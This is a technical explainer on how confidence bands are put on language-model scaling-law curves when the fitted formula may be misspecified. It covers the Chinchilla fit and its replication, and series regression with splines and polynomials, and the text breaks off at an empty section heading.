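# Confidence bands for scaling-law curves when the fitted formula may be wrong

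## Scaling curves, fitted formulas and confidence bands

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a set of small models, plot their error against model size, data or computing power, fit a curve to the points, and use it to predict the error at sizes nobody has trained yet. The largest models cost so much that a developer can usually afford to train each one only once, so the developer has to rely on the curve instead of trial and error to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

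A forecast of this kind needs an error bar, and the usual methods for computing one assume that the fitted formula has the right shape. Scaling formulas often have only two to five unknown constants, so a moderate number of runs can estimate them precisely and produce narrow error bars. These are fine if the formula is right, but if the true curve has a shape the formula cannot match, they surround the wrong value. An alternative is series regression, in which the analyst replaces the fixed formula with a sum of simple functions and adds more of them as the data grow. It also allows a single band around the whole curve, whereas the usual methods give a separate bar at each point.

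### Compute, loss and the floor

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a transformer, the design behind most large language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations per token. Passing one token through the model takes about 2N operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4N. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about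 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over positions and measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent.

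No model can reduce the expected loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that expected loss exactly equals the entropy of the next token given the preceding tokens, plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the true probabilities and the model's. The entropy depends only on the text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss.

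The irreducible loss, or floor, is hard to estimate because nobody observes it. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language even with data from the largest models of the day, and more recent work still relies on extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, extrapolated from the losses of publicly released models. The best loss any reference model achieved under the same settings was 0.638, and the remaining gap of about 7 per cent is inferred from the shape of a curve.

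### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^21 to 10^22. Scaling plots use such axes for both compute and loss, because a power law then becomes a straight line. If L = A C^(−a), taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log A − a log C,

which is a line with slope −a. Kaplan and colleagues found a compute exponent of about 0.050, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, wherever on the line one starts.

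Adding a floor gives the compute form of the scaling law:

L(C) = E + A C^(−a).

E is the irreducible loss, and A and a describe how fast the rest disappears. This curve is no longer straight on logarithmic axes. Its slope is −a multiplied by (L − E)/L, the share of the loss that is still reducible. When the loss is far above E, that share is close to one and the curve looks like a pure power law. As the loss approaches E, the share shrinks and the curve flattens, rising above the line that fitted its early part. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) accordingly treats the straight-line law as an approximation valid only far above E. Henighan and colleagues recovered a straight line in their plots by subtracting E before taking logarithms, but E then has to be estimated in the same fit.

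### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted pure power laws, with no floor, to the loss as a function of model size, data and compute. They saw no sign of flattening at the upper end, but pointed out that the lines had to level off somewhere because language has non-zero entropy. They also noted that two of the lines contradict each other if extended far enough, because the loss predicted from compute falls below the loss attainable with the amount of text that such training would use. The two lines cross near 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

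Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

A and a have different values here than in the compute form. E is again the entropy of text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) disputes the confidence intervals reported with the fit.

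The compute form follows from this one if the developer splits each compute budget optimally between model size and data. With C = 6ND held constant, making the model 1 per cent larger means training on about 1 per cent less data. At the optimal split, the benefit of the larger model exactly offsets the harm from the smaller dataset, so a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b. The two penalty terms therefore keep a constant ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is C^(−0.15) with the fitted exponents.

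Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. This corrected Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, with N growing as C^0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on most evaluations for the same compute. Their formula was named after Chinchilla, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used form.

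The formula is widely used but may not be the true form, and its inventors, Hoffmann and colleagues, had doubts about it. Under the formula, the best model size is an exact power of compute, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. They saw that line bend at high budgets and warned that projections from very small models differ from projections from larger ones. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, give a theoretical reason to expect extra curvature. In their model, the size penalty is a sum of three power terms with different exponents, and the smaller terms fade only as models grow. They add that fitting several power laws at once to a narrow range of pilot runs is numerically unreliable, because the terms look almost alike over that range. An analyst may therefore have good reason to doubt the formula and still be unable to fit the better one.

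### An invented example

The problem is easier to see where the truth is known, so take an invented case. Let

x = (log10 C − 20)/2,

which puts 10^18 FLOP at x = −1, 10^20 at x = 0 and 10^22 at x = 1. One unit of x is a hundredfold increase in compute. The outcome y is the natural logarithm of the loss, "log loss" for short, and its true average at each x is

g(x) = 1 − 0.23x + 0.03x^2.

Individual runs scatter around this curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 1 per cent of the loss. An analyst has 200 runs, evenly spaced from x = −1 to x = 1. She does not know g and fits a straight line, which is a power law without a floor.

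These 200 models are invented, but their compute range and noise are realistic. *Skaling* (2026) tests scaling formulas on a grid of 404 real runs between 1.6 × 10^18 and 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly the same range as in the example. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed moves the loss by roughly 0.02. The invented noise is 0.027 in the middle of the example's range, where the loss is about 2.7 nats.

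The term 0.03x^2 bends the curve upward, as a loss floor does. The last column below gives the log loss from the Chinchilla formula, using the published constants and the best split between model size and data at each compute budget.

| Compute (FLOP) | x | True log loss in the example | Log loss from the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | −1 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 10^20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
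| 10^22 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, the invented curve bends only about half as much as the Chinchilla curve, so the example does not exaggerate the difficulty. The invented curve is a quadratic, which can approximate a curve with a floor only over a limited range. It turns upward at about x = 3.8, so it should not be used that far out.

### What an error bar is meant to cover

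The function g is a regression function, which gives the average outcome at each value of the input. Each observation is y = g(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero. For scaling curves, the average runs over all the models that one training recipe could produce at a given budget, so g depends heavily on the recipe. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many hyperparameter settings (learning rate and the like) they tried at each size. They found no visible law with 4 settings but obtained an accurate one with 256. Poor tuning adds scatter and also raises the average loss, most in small models, which changes the curve the analyst is trying to estimate.

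An estimate of g(x) would change slightly if someone repeated the whole experiment with fresh noise. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over such repetitions. The analyst's runs are evenly spaced around x = 0, so the height of her fitted line there is the mean of her 200 outcomes. Its standard error is therefore 0.01/√200, or about 0.0007. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about ±0.0014.

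Coverage is the share of repetitions of an experiment in which an interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain. A 95 per cent interval should have 95 per cent coverage. Whether it does depends on the method and the true curve, and the analyst cannot tell from one data set.

An interval can be for the average curve or for the result of a single new run, and people often confuse the two. The interval of ±0.0014 is for the average. A prediction interval for one new run at x = 0 must also allow for that run's own noise, which widens it to about ±0.02. More data would shrink the interval for the average towards zero but would barely narrow the prediction interval. Even if the straight line were exactly right, a new run would land inside the narrower interval only about 11 per cent of the time. A developer about to train one large model therefore needs the prediction interval, while someone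 comparing the average curves of two architectures needs the interval for the average.

Intervals for the average curve also differ in how much of the curve they cover at once. A pointwise interval has its stated coverage at one x chosen in advance. A uniform band contains the whole curve over a stated range with the stated probability:

P( lower(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ upper(x) for every x in the range ) = 0.95.

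A uniform band has to be wider than the band formed by joining pointwise intervals. If the errors at 20 points were independent, 95 per cent intervals at those points would all contain the true values only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). Errors at neighbouring points on a fitted curve are correlated, which reduces this shortfall but does not remove it.

A method may reach 95 per cent coverage for each possible curve once the sample is large enough, but the required size may depend on the curve. An analyst who doesn't know the curve can't tell whether her 200 runs suffice. A band is honest if, in large samples, its coverage holds for every function in a stated class, with the same sample size sufficing for all of them. The class has to be explicit. It might contain every curve whose second derivative in x stays below some limit. A limit of 0.1 would include g, whose second derivative is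 0.06, but a limit of 0.05 would exclude it, so the guarantee would not apply to g.

The fitted formula may also have the wrong shape. In *Some New Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Series*, Belloni, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2012) call g the target function and the best least-squares approximation to it within the chosen family the surrogate function. The approximation error, r(x), is the target minus the surrogate. The formula is misspecified if r(x) does not shrink to zero as the data grow, even if the analyst adds terms along the way. A straight line fitted to g is misspecified because it cannot include g's x^2 term. Belloni and colleagues state that their inference tools are valid for the surrogate and carry over to the target only where the approximation error is small compared with the estimation error. That is a strict requirement when the standard error is 0.0007.

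Does the error bar on the analyst's line cover the true curve between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, where she has runs? Does it also cover the true curve at 10^24 FLOP (x = 2), where she has none?

The second question requires a hundredfold extrapolation, which is modest by the field's standards. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the compute form, including its floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the run began, and the final loss matched it closely. Most published fits rest on much less evidence. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most of those reporting the number of data points per law had used fewer than 50. They found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

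## How parametric scaling fits get their error bars

To put an error bar on a fitted formula, an analyst estimates how much its constants would have changed if the training runs had come out slightly differently. This takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the error bar wrong even if the curve still looks fine. Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla formula with intervals about fifty times too narrow, and no one explained why until two years later.

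### Fitting the constants

The analyst first chooses which runs to fit, and often leaves some out. Li and colleagues note that the smallest models and datasets in a study can produce outliers, which researchers then drop.

Next comes the search for constants. For each run, the residual r is the logarithm of the loss the formula predicts minus the logarithm of the loss observed. Least squares would minimise the sum of the r². Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss instead, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

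H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

They set δ to 0.001, or a tenth of one per cent of the loss. If runs scatter by 1 per cent, as in the invented example, only about 8 per cent of the residuals are small enough to fall in the quadratic part. The fit then comes close to minimising the sum of absolute residuals, so it follows the median of the runs instead of their mean, and a few badly trained models hardly move it. However, with bell-shaped noise, the standard errors are up to a quarter larger than those from least squares.

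The sum of Huber losses can have several local minima, and an optimiser that only moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Analysts therefore repeat the search from many starting points and keep the fit with the lowest loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* follows Hoffmann and colleagues in using a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values for each of the two exponents and for log E, and six each for log A and log B.

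### Resampling and curvature

The bootstrap is the more common-sense way to put error bars on a fit. Given 240 runs, the analyst draws 240 times with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the formula to the new set. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a few thousand estimates of each constant and each prediction. The middle 95 per cent of each set of estimates forms the interval. *Chinchilla Scaling* uses 4,000 refits.

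The delta method needs only one fit. If the objective rises steeply when a constant moves away from its best value, the data determine that constant well. If the objective is nearly flat, they do not. For least squares, this curvature, together with the size of the noise, gives a covariance matrix V for the constants. A prediction f depends on all of them, and its variance is approximately

Var(f) ≈ dᵀ V d,

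where d lists the derivatives of f with respect to each constant. The approximation treats f as a straight line over the likely range of the constants. It works well when the constants are precise and badly when they are not.

The delta method also works poorly when δ is tiny. Most runs then fall in the linear part of the Huber loss, which has no curvature of its own, so they add almost nothing to the curvature that the calculation needs. A covariance matrix computed directly from this objective can therefore be meaningless. The bootstrap avoids this problem, provided that every refit reaches its minimum.

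### How the bar widens with distance

The delta method does make it easy to see how error grows outside the data. Suppose the analyst knows the floor E. She subtracts it from each loss to get the excess loss, and writes u for log C. The compute form of the scaling law becomes a straight line with noise of standard deviation σ:

log(L − E) = log A − a u + noise.

A least-squares line passes through the mean point of the data. Its height at a new budget u* is therefore

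m − â(u* − ū),

where ū is the mean of u over the n runs, m is the mean of their log excess losses and â is the estimated exponent. The errors in m and â are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance simply add. Being an average of n noisy values, m has variance σ²/n. The exponent has variance σ²/(n s²), where s is the standard deviation of log compute across the runs. The variance of the predicted log excess loss is then

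(σ²/n) × [1 + ((u* − ū)/s)²].

The second term dominates far from the data, where the standard error grows in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the centre of the runs. An error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted excess loss by 5 per cent over a hundredfold extrapolation and by 10 per cent over a ten-thousandfold one. The analyst multiplies the standard error of the log excess by the predicted excess to get the standard error of the loss, because L = E + exp(log excess) and the exponential is its own derivative.

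The formula applies directly to the invented analyst, whose line has a floor of zero. Her 95 per cent error bar for log loss doubles from ±0.0014 at the centre of her runs to ±0.0028 at her largest budget, 10^22 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times that budget, it reaches ±0.0050, or about half a per cent of the loss in either direction.

In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) draw a band of this kind around synthetic pilot runs. The band widens with distance from the runs, and they label it as conditional on the floor and the power law. They add that estimating the floor brings further uncertainty, tied to the uncertainty in the amplitude A and the exponent.

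### What estimating the floor adds

The estimates of the floor and the exponent are tied because a higher floor and a steeper exponent can almost cancel over the range of the data. For example, the compute-optimal Chinchilla curve from the published constants has E = 1.69 and a compute exponent of 0.154. An analyst might have 200 runs that follow this curve between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, with noise of 1 per cent of the loss. If she raises E to 1.74 and refits the rest, the exponent moves to about 0.162. The two curves then differ by only about 0.004 nats on average within her range, far less than the scatter of a single run. But at 10^24 FLOP they are 0.02 nats apart, and the gap keeps growing towards 0.05 nats as compute increases.

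With the delta method, this near-cancellation produces wider error bars. The table gives the 95 per cent half-widths for the average loss, in nats, assuming the formula is exactly right.

| Compute (FLOP) | Floor known | Floor estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 10^22 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 10^24 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 10^26 | 0.003 | 0.032 |

Knowing the floor barely changes the error bar in the middle of the data, but at a hundred times the size of the largest run, not knowing it makes the bar more than five times wider. With the floor known, the bar in nats shrinks slightly at the end of the extrapolation because the excess loss is shrinking, though the percentage error in the excess still grows. The estimate of the floor has an interval of about ±0.05. An analyst who takes the floor from someone else's fit and treats it as known therefore reports a much narrower error bar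 for her extrapolation without reducing the actual uncertainty.

Lilian Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) includes a toy simulation of this sensitivity in its section on the difficulties of fitting. According to DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), readers can change the precision of the recorded losses, the noise and the range of the fit, and see small changes produce very different curves and resource forecasts.

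In the 200-run example, doubling the noise doubles every bar. Rounding the losses to one decimal place adds an error about as large as the noise, which widens the bars by roughly half. The range of compute the runs cover matters most. If the same 200 runs cover only 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, half the original range on a logarithmic axis, the bar at 10^24 grows from ±0.02 to about ±0.08. The analyst has to extrapolate further, and she sees less of the bend needed to estimate the floor and exponent separately. She would need about sixteen times as many runs to make up the loss.

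### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to all the runs. Under the formula, the best model size grows as compute to the power b/(a+b). The first two methods put this exponent near 0.5, while the formula gave 0.454, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455.

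In April 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the third method in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from a published scatter plot that showed each model's size and compute by position and its loss by colour. They converted the plot to a vector format, extracted each point's coordinates and colour, and matched the colours to the plot's colour scale. The scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left five out of the main fit. Those five had very little training text for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter, and unusually high losses.

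They then fitted the same formula, with the same Huber loss, to the remaining 240 runs.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| b/(a+b) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The new B is five times the old one, but the difference is not statistically significant on its own, because changes in B and b can offset each other, as changes in the floor and the exponent can. The differences in E and b are significant. A joint test of all five constants, which accounts for this, gave a p-value below 10^−48.

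When compute is divided between parameters and tokens in the way that is optimal under each fit, the original constants and the refit both predict a loss of 2.55 nats at 10^20 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the original predicts 1.90 and the refit 1.96. The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters differs much more. At the scale of the Chinchilla model, it is about 70 under the original constants and about 20 under the refit, and Hoffmann and colleagues used about 20.

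The intervals were stranger still. The refit gave a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent b/(a+b), and so an 80 per cent interval about 0.05 wide. The original interval was 0.001 wide. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval fifty times narrower needs 50², or 2,500, times as many runs. Starting from 240, that makes 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. (With the unrounded ratio of 46 the answer is nearer 510,000, which hardly rescues the interval.)

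This width affects the model size predicted for a larger run. As *Thoughts on Chinchilla* points out, the full Chinchilla run used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about two orders of magnitude more than the largest fixed-budget experiment, at 3 × 10^21. Over that distance, the two ends of an interval 0.001 wide lead to model sizes half a per cent apart, while those of an interval 0.05 wide lead to sizes 30 per cent apart.

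*Chinchilla Scaling* traces the problem to two causes, one of which was rounding. The body of the original paper gives b as 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens, the rounded value makes the data term about 13 per cent too large. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap in fit between the original constants and the new ones, but a significant difference remained.

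The other cause was that the optimiser stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. The average and the sum have the same minimum, but an optimiser stops once its progress falls below a preset tolerance. Averaging over 400 runs made progress look 400 times smaller, so the search ended before it reached the best constants. Each bootstrap refit also stopped close to where it had started, so the refits resembled one another and the tiny interval reflected how little the optimiser had moved.

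Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this account after the first version of the replication appeared. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, explained that the averaging had caused both the poor constants and the narrow intervals.

By then other researchers had built on the original constants. Epoch AI's summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* lists work on the trade-off between training and running costs, an estimate of carbon emissions, a widely read essay on running out of training text, and several of Epoch AI's own studies. Epoch AI warns that many of these results may need revision.

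### A correct fit of the wrong formula

*Chinchilla Scaling* shows that the mismatch between 70 and 20 tokens per parameter came from the unfinished search, so it isn't evidence that the formula has the wrong shape. Once the search ran to the end, the formula fit the 240 runs well and agreed with the other two methods. It did badly only on the five runs that the refit left out.

The corrected interval still depends on the formula being right. Every bootstrap refit uses the same formula, so any error in its shape appears in all of them and adds nothing to their spread. The delta method has the same limitation because it accounts only for uncertainty in the formula's constants, not in the choice of formula.

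The invented analyst's prediction is off because she fits a straight line to a curved relationship, not because of a computing mistake. Her least-squares line has an exact solution, so no search can stop early. As she adds runs, the line's prediction at 10^20 FLOP converges to 1.01, but the true log loss there is 1.00. This error of 0.01 is about seven times the half-width of her error bar. Robust variance formulas would correct the bar's width for some effects of the wrong shape, but would not move its centre. More runs would make the problem worse by narrowing the bar around 1.01.

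### What the intervals leave out

The largest omission from these error bars is uncertainty about the form of the fitted formula, and recent papers are not always clear about this. Zhao and Ren are unusually explicit, stating both assumptions behind their band. They recommend testing a fit on held-out larger runs and repeated seeds, and checking the residuals for trends, before relying on it for a bigger budget.

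*Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2026) fitted four formulas to image models trained on at most 50 million image presentations and tested the formulas on longer runs. Its confidence intervals are for the average prediction error on those longer runs, so they describe how well a formula did on the runs tested and are not bands around the scaling curve. The choice of formula mattered a good deal. On ImageNet, the formula with the closest fit to the short runs gave the least accurate predictions for the longer ones.

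The same study used a single random seed for every run, which Barseghyan and colleagues say leaves robustness across seeds untested. Runs with different budgets also shared their early training and branched off only for the final stage. This saves a lot of compute, but runs that share a history probably share some of their noise. An ordinary bootstrap would miss this because it treats each run as independent. If the invented analyst's 200 runs were really 50 training histories with four branches each, and the branches of a history shared all their noise, she would have only 50 independent observations and her error bars should be twice as wide. Resampling whole histories instead of single runs would give roughly the right width.

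An interval is also calculated with the training and analysis choices held fixed. Kaplan and colleagues disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues about how fast model size should grow with compute, and no plausible resampling of either set of runs would have given an interval that covered the other's answer. Replications reviewed by Li and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to learning-rate schedules, other training settings and which parameters were counted.

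The choice of runs is harder to judge from outside. Epoch AI's researchers left out five runs, and Barseghyan and colleagues left out some unstable ones. Both had reasons and disclosed the exclusions. But the usual interval treats the final list of runs as given, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which runs belong in the fit. An analyst can at least refit with and without the doubtful runs and report how far the forecast moves.

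### How much papers report

Readers can check an interval only if the paper explains how the curve was fitted. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that 45 quantified a scaling law, but only 28 described the curve fitting. Twenty-three did not describe the optimisation, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute. Nineteen provided analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or saved models needed to repeat the fit. The Chinchilla intervals were faulty because the code averaged where it should have summed, and most of this literature omits that kind of detail.

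The survey's summary counts and its short checklist for authors both omit error bars, probably because it is hard to ask for good intervals while half the papers do not say how they got the curve. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, likewise found little work on how best to estimate and interpret scaling laws. They gathered results from 485 published models and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws.

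Small samples are a further problem, which better reporting cannot fix. Li and colleagues found that some of the papers that reported the number of points behind each law used as few as four. A power law with a floor has three constants, so fitting it to four runs leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise. The bootstrap is also unreliable here, because about a third of all resamples of four runs contain only one or two distinct runs, which cannot determine three constants.

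## Estimating a curve by series least squares

In series regression, each fit is an ordinary linear regression. The analyst starts with a list of k simple functions, called basis functions, and collects them in a vector p(x). She then evaluates the functions at each run's compute and regresses log loss on the resulting k numbers. The regression gives a vector of weights b, and the estimated curve is

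ĝ(x) = p(x)′b = b₁p₁(x) + … + b_k p_k(x).

With p(x) = (1, x), this is the straight line from the running example. With unlimited runs the weights would settle at some value β, and p(x)′β is the surrogate function. Belloni and colleagues split the error of the estimate accordingly:

ĝ(x) − g(x) = p(x)′(b − β) − r(x).

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks as runs accumulate. The approximation error r(x) stays the same until the analyst changes the list.

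In the running example, x² averages 1/3 over the evenly spaced runs. The closest straight line to g is therefore 1.01 − 0.23x, which leaves

r(x) = 0.03(x² − 1/3).

The approximation error is −0.01 in the middle of the range and 0.02 at both ends. Adding x² as a third basis function removes this error, because g then belongs to the family. The typical sampling error rises only slightly, from 0.0010 to 0.0012.

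Real scaling curves are unlikely to be exact quadratics. If the true curve were the compute-optimal Chinchilla curve, three polynomial terms would leave a typical approximation error of about 0.0006 between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. The largest error would be 0.0017, at 10^22, not far below the standard error of 0.0021 there. A fourth term would reduce the typical approximation error to less than 0.0001.

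### Polynomials, splines and separate pieces

The most familiar basis is the powers of x (1, x, x², x³ and so on). The higher powers are strongly correlated, which makes the regression numerically unstable, so software often replaces them with Legendre polynomials. These are combinations of the same powers, so they give the same fitted curve, but they are uncorrelated over the range of x.

Power laws have the near-overlap that Zhao and Ren warn about, although they look like a more natural basis for scaling data. Between 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, for example, C^(−0.15) and C^(−0.20) have a correlation of 0.998.

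A spline is a chain of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. A linear spline is a bent line, while a cubic spline joins its pieces so smoothly that the knots aren't visible. On a log-compute axis, evenly spaced knots are a constant factor apart, so knots at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 sit at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. Software usually fits a spline as a weighted sum of B-splines, functions that are each zero outside a few neighbouring intervals. An odd result at 10^18 FLOP then has little effect on the fit at 10^22, whereas in a polynomial fit every run affects the whole curve.

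The analyst can also fit a separate polynomial in each interval without joining them. The theoretical guarantees for this basis are about as good as those for splines, but the fitted curve can jump at the boundaries, which is a drawback for a scaling curve.

Belloni and colleagues point out that a series can contain a theory-based model as its first few terms, so the analyst can keep the power law whichever basis she picks. On logarithmic axes, the terms 1 and x are a power law without a floor, and the remaining terms measure departures from it. A floor is harder to include because the logarithm of E + A C^(−a) is not linear in E. Treating one unknown constant as known makes the fit linear. One option is to fix E and use log(L − E) as the outcome. Another is to fix the exponent a and regress the loss itself on 1 and C^(−a), which makes the floor a regression coefficient.

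### Basis length and the Lebesgue factor

Suppose the analyst has transformed her basis functions so that, across her runs, they are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of one. The standard error of the curve at x is then σ‖p(x)‖/√n, where ‖p(x)‖ is the length of the basis vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The squared length averages k over the runs, so the maximum length is at least √k.

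The maximum stays within a constant multiple of √k for B-splines and separate pieces, but for Legendre polynomials it is k and occurs at both ends of the range. In the running example, the standard error at 10^22 FLOP would be about 0.0071 with ten polynomial terms, compared with 0.0022 with a constant in each of ten equal intervals. Error at the upper end matters for scaling work because the largest and most expensive runs are there.

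The other quantity, the Lebesgue factor, relates the largest approximation error to the root-mean-square error. Least squares makes the average squared error small, but the fitted curve can still be far off at one point. If the root-mean-square approximation error is at most c for every curve in a class, the Lebesgue factor is the number ℓ such that the error at every point is at most ℓc. For the straight line in the running example, the root-mean-square error is 0.0089 and the largest error is 0.02, a ratio of 2.2.

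For splines, the factor stays below a fixed constant no matter how many terms the analyst adds, provided the knots are roughly evenly spaced and no part of the range lacks data. For Legendre polynomials, it can grow in proportion to k, but this is the worst case over all continuous curves, and polynomials often do well on the smooth curves people fit in practice.

Belloni and colleagues give an example in which they know the true curve. They used 1990 census data to compute the average log wage of prime-age American men at each of 12 levels of education, then approximated that curve with three terms and with eight.

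| Basis | Terms | Root-mean-square error | Worst error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spline | 3 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| Linear spline | 8 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Polynomial | 8 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.4 |

These errors come only from approximation, because the authors treated the census averages as the truth. The polynomial's ratio did not grow sharply, and with eight terms the polynomial did better than the spline. Even with eight terms for 12 points, the worst error was still about 12 per cent of the wage, because the wage curve has jumps that smooth functions fit poorly.

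### How fast the error shrinks

Longer lists reduce approximation error and increase sampling error. For a function of one variable with smoothness s, the root-mean-square error of the estimated curve is of order

√(k/n) + k^(−s).

Roughly, s counts how many derivatives of the curve are bounded, so s = 2 describes a curve whose slope cannot change abruptly. The spline's pieces must have a high enough degree for that smoothness to reduce the error. The total is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which happens when k grows as n^(1/(2s+1)). The error then shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+1)).

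With s = 2, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many runs and 1.4 times as many terms. With a correct formula it would take four times as many runs, so doing without the formula requires only modestly more. The difference grows for rougher curves. With s = 1, halving the error takes eight times as many runs.

A band around the whole curve depends on the worst error anywhere in the range. Under further conditions, this is of order

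√(k log k / n) + k^(−s),

where the logarithm allows for the many places at which the sampling error could be large. The best k is then of order (n/log n)^(1/(2s+1)), and the worst error shrinks as (log n/n)^(s/(2s+1)). No estimator can improve on this rate for every curve of smoothness s, as Charles Stone showed in 1982.

Chen and Christensen (2014), in *Optimal Uniform Convergence Rates and Asymptotic Normality for Series Estimators*, prove that splines and wavelets reach Stone's rate even when the noise has heavy tails and the inputs are dependent over time. The result doesn't cover runs that branch from a shared training history, because it requires each error to average zero given everything that came before, and a shared error violates that requirement.

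The rates also assume that k log k is small relative to n for splines, and that k² log k is small relative to n for polynomials. With 200 runs and ten terms, the ratios to n are 0.12 and 1.15, so the theory gives little justification for using a polynomial of that length. The number of distinct compute budgets also limits k. A study with runs at five budgets can estimate at most five terms, however many seeds it uses.

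Rates leave out the constants, so a numerical example of the trade-off is useful. Suppose the analyst, not knowing that a quadratic would be exact, fits a linear spline with evenly spaced knots to her 200 runs. The table gives root-mean-square errors in thousandths of a unit of log loss.

| Terms k | Approximation error | Sampling error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.94 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.22 | 2.55 |
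| 4 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 2.01 |

Adding a single knot at 10^20 FLOP to the straight line removes most of its error. Five terms are best, but four or six are nearly as good. The three-term quadratic has a combined error of 1.22, so guessing the right family still reduces the error.

### Choosing k for prediction

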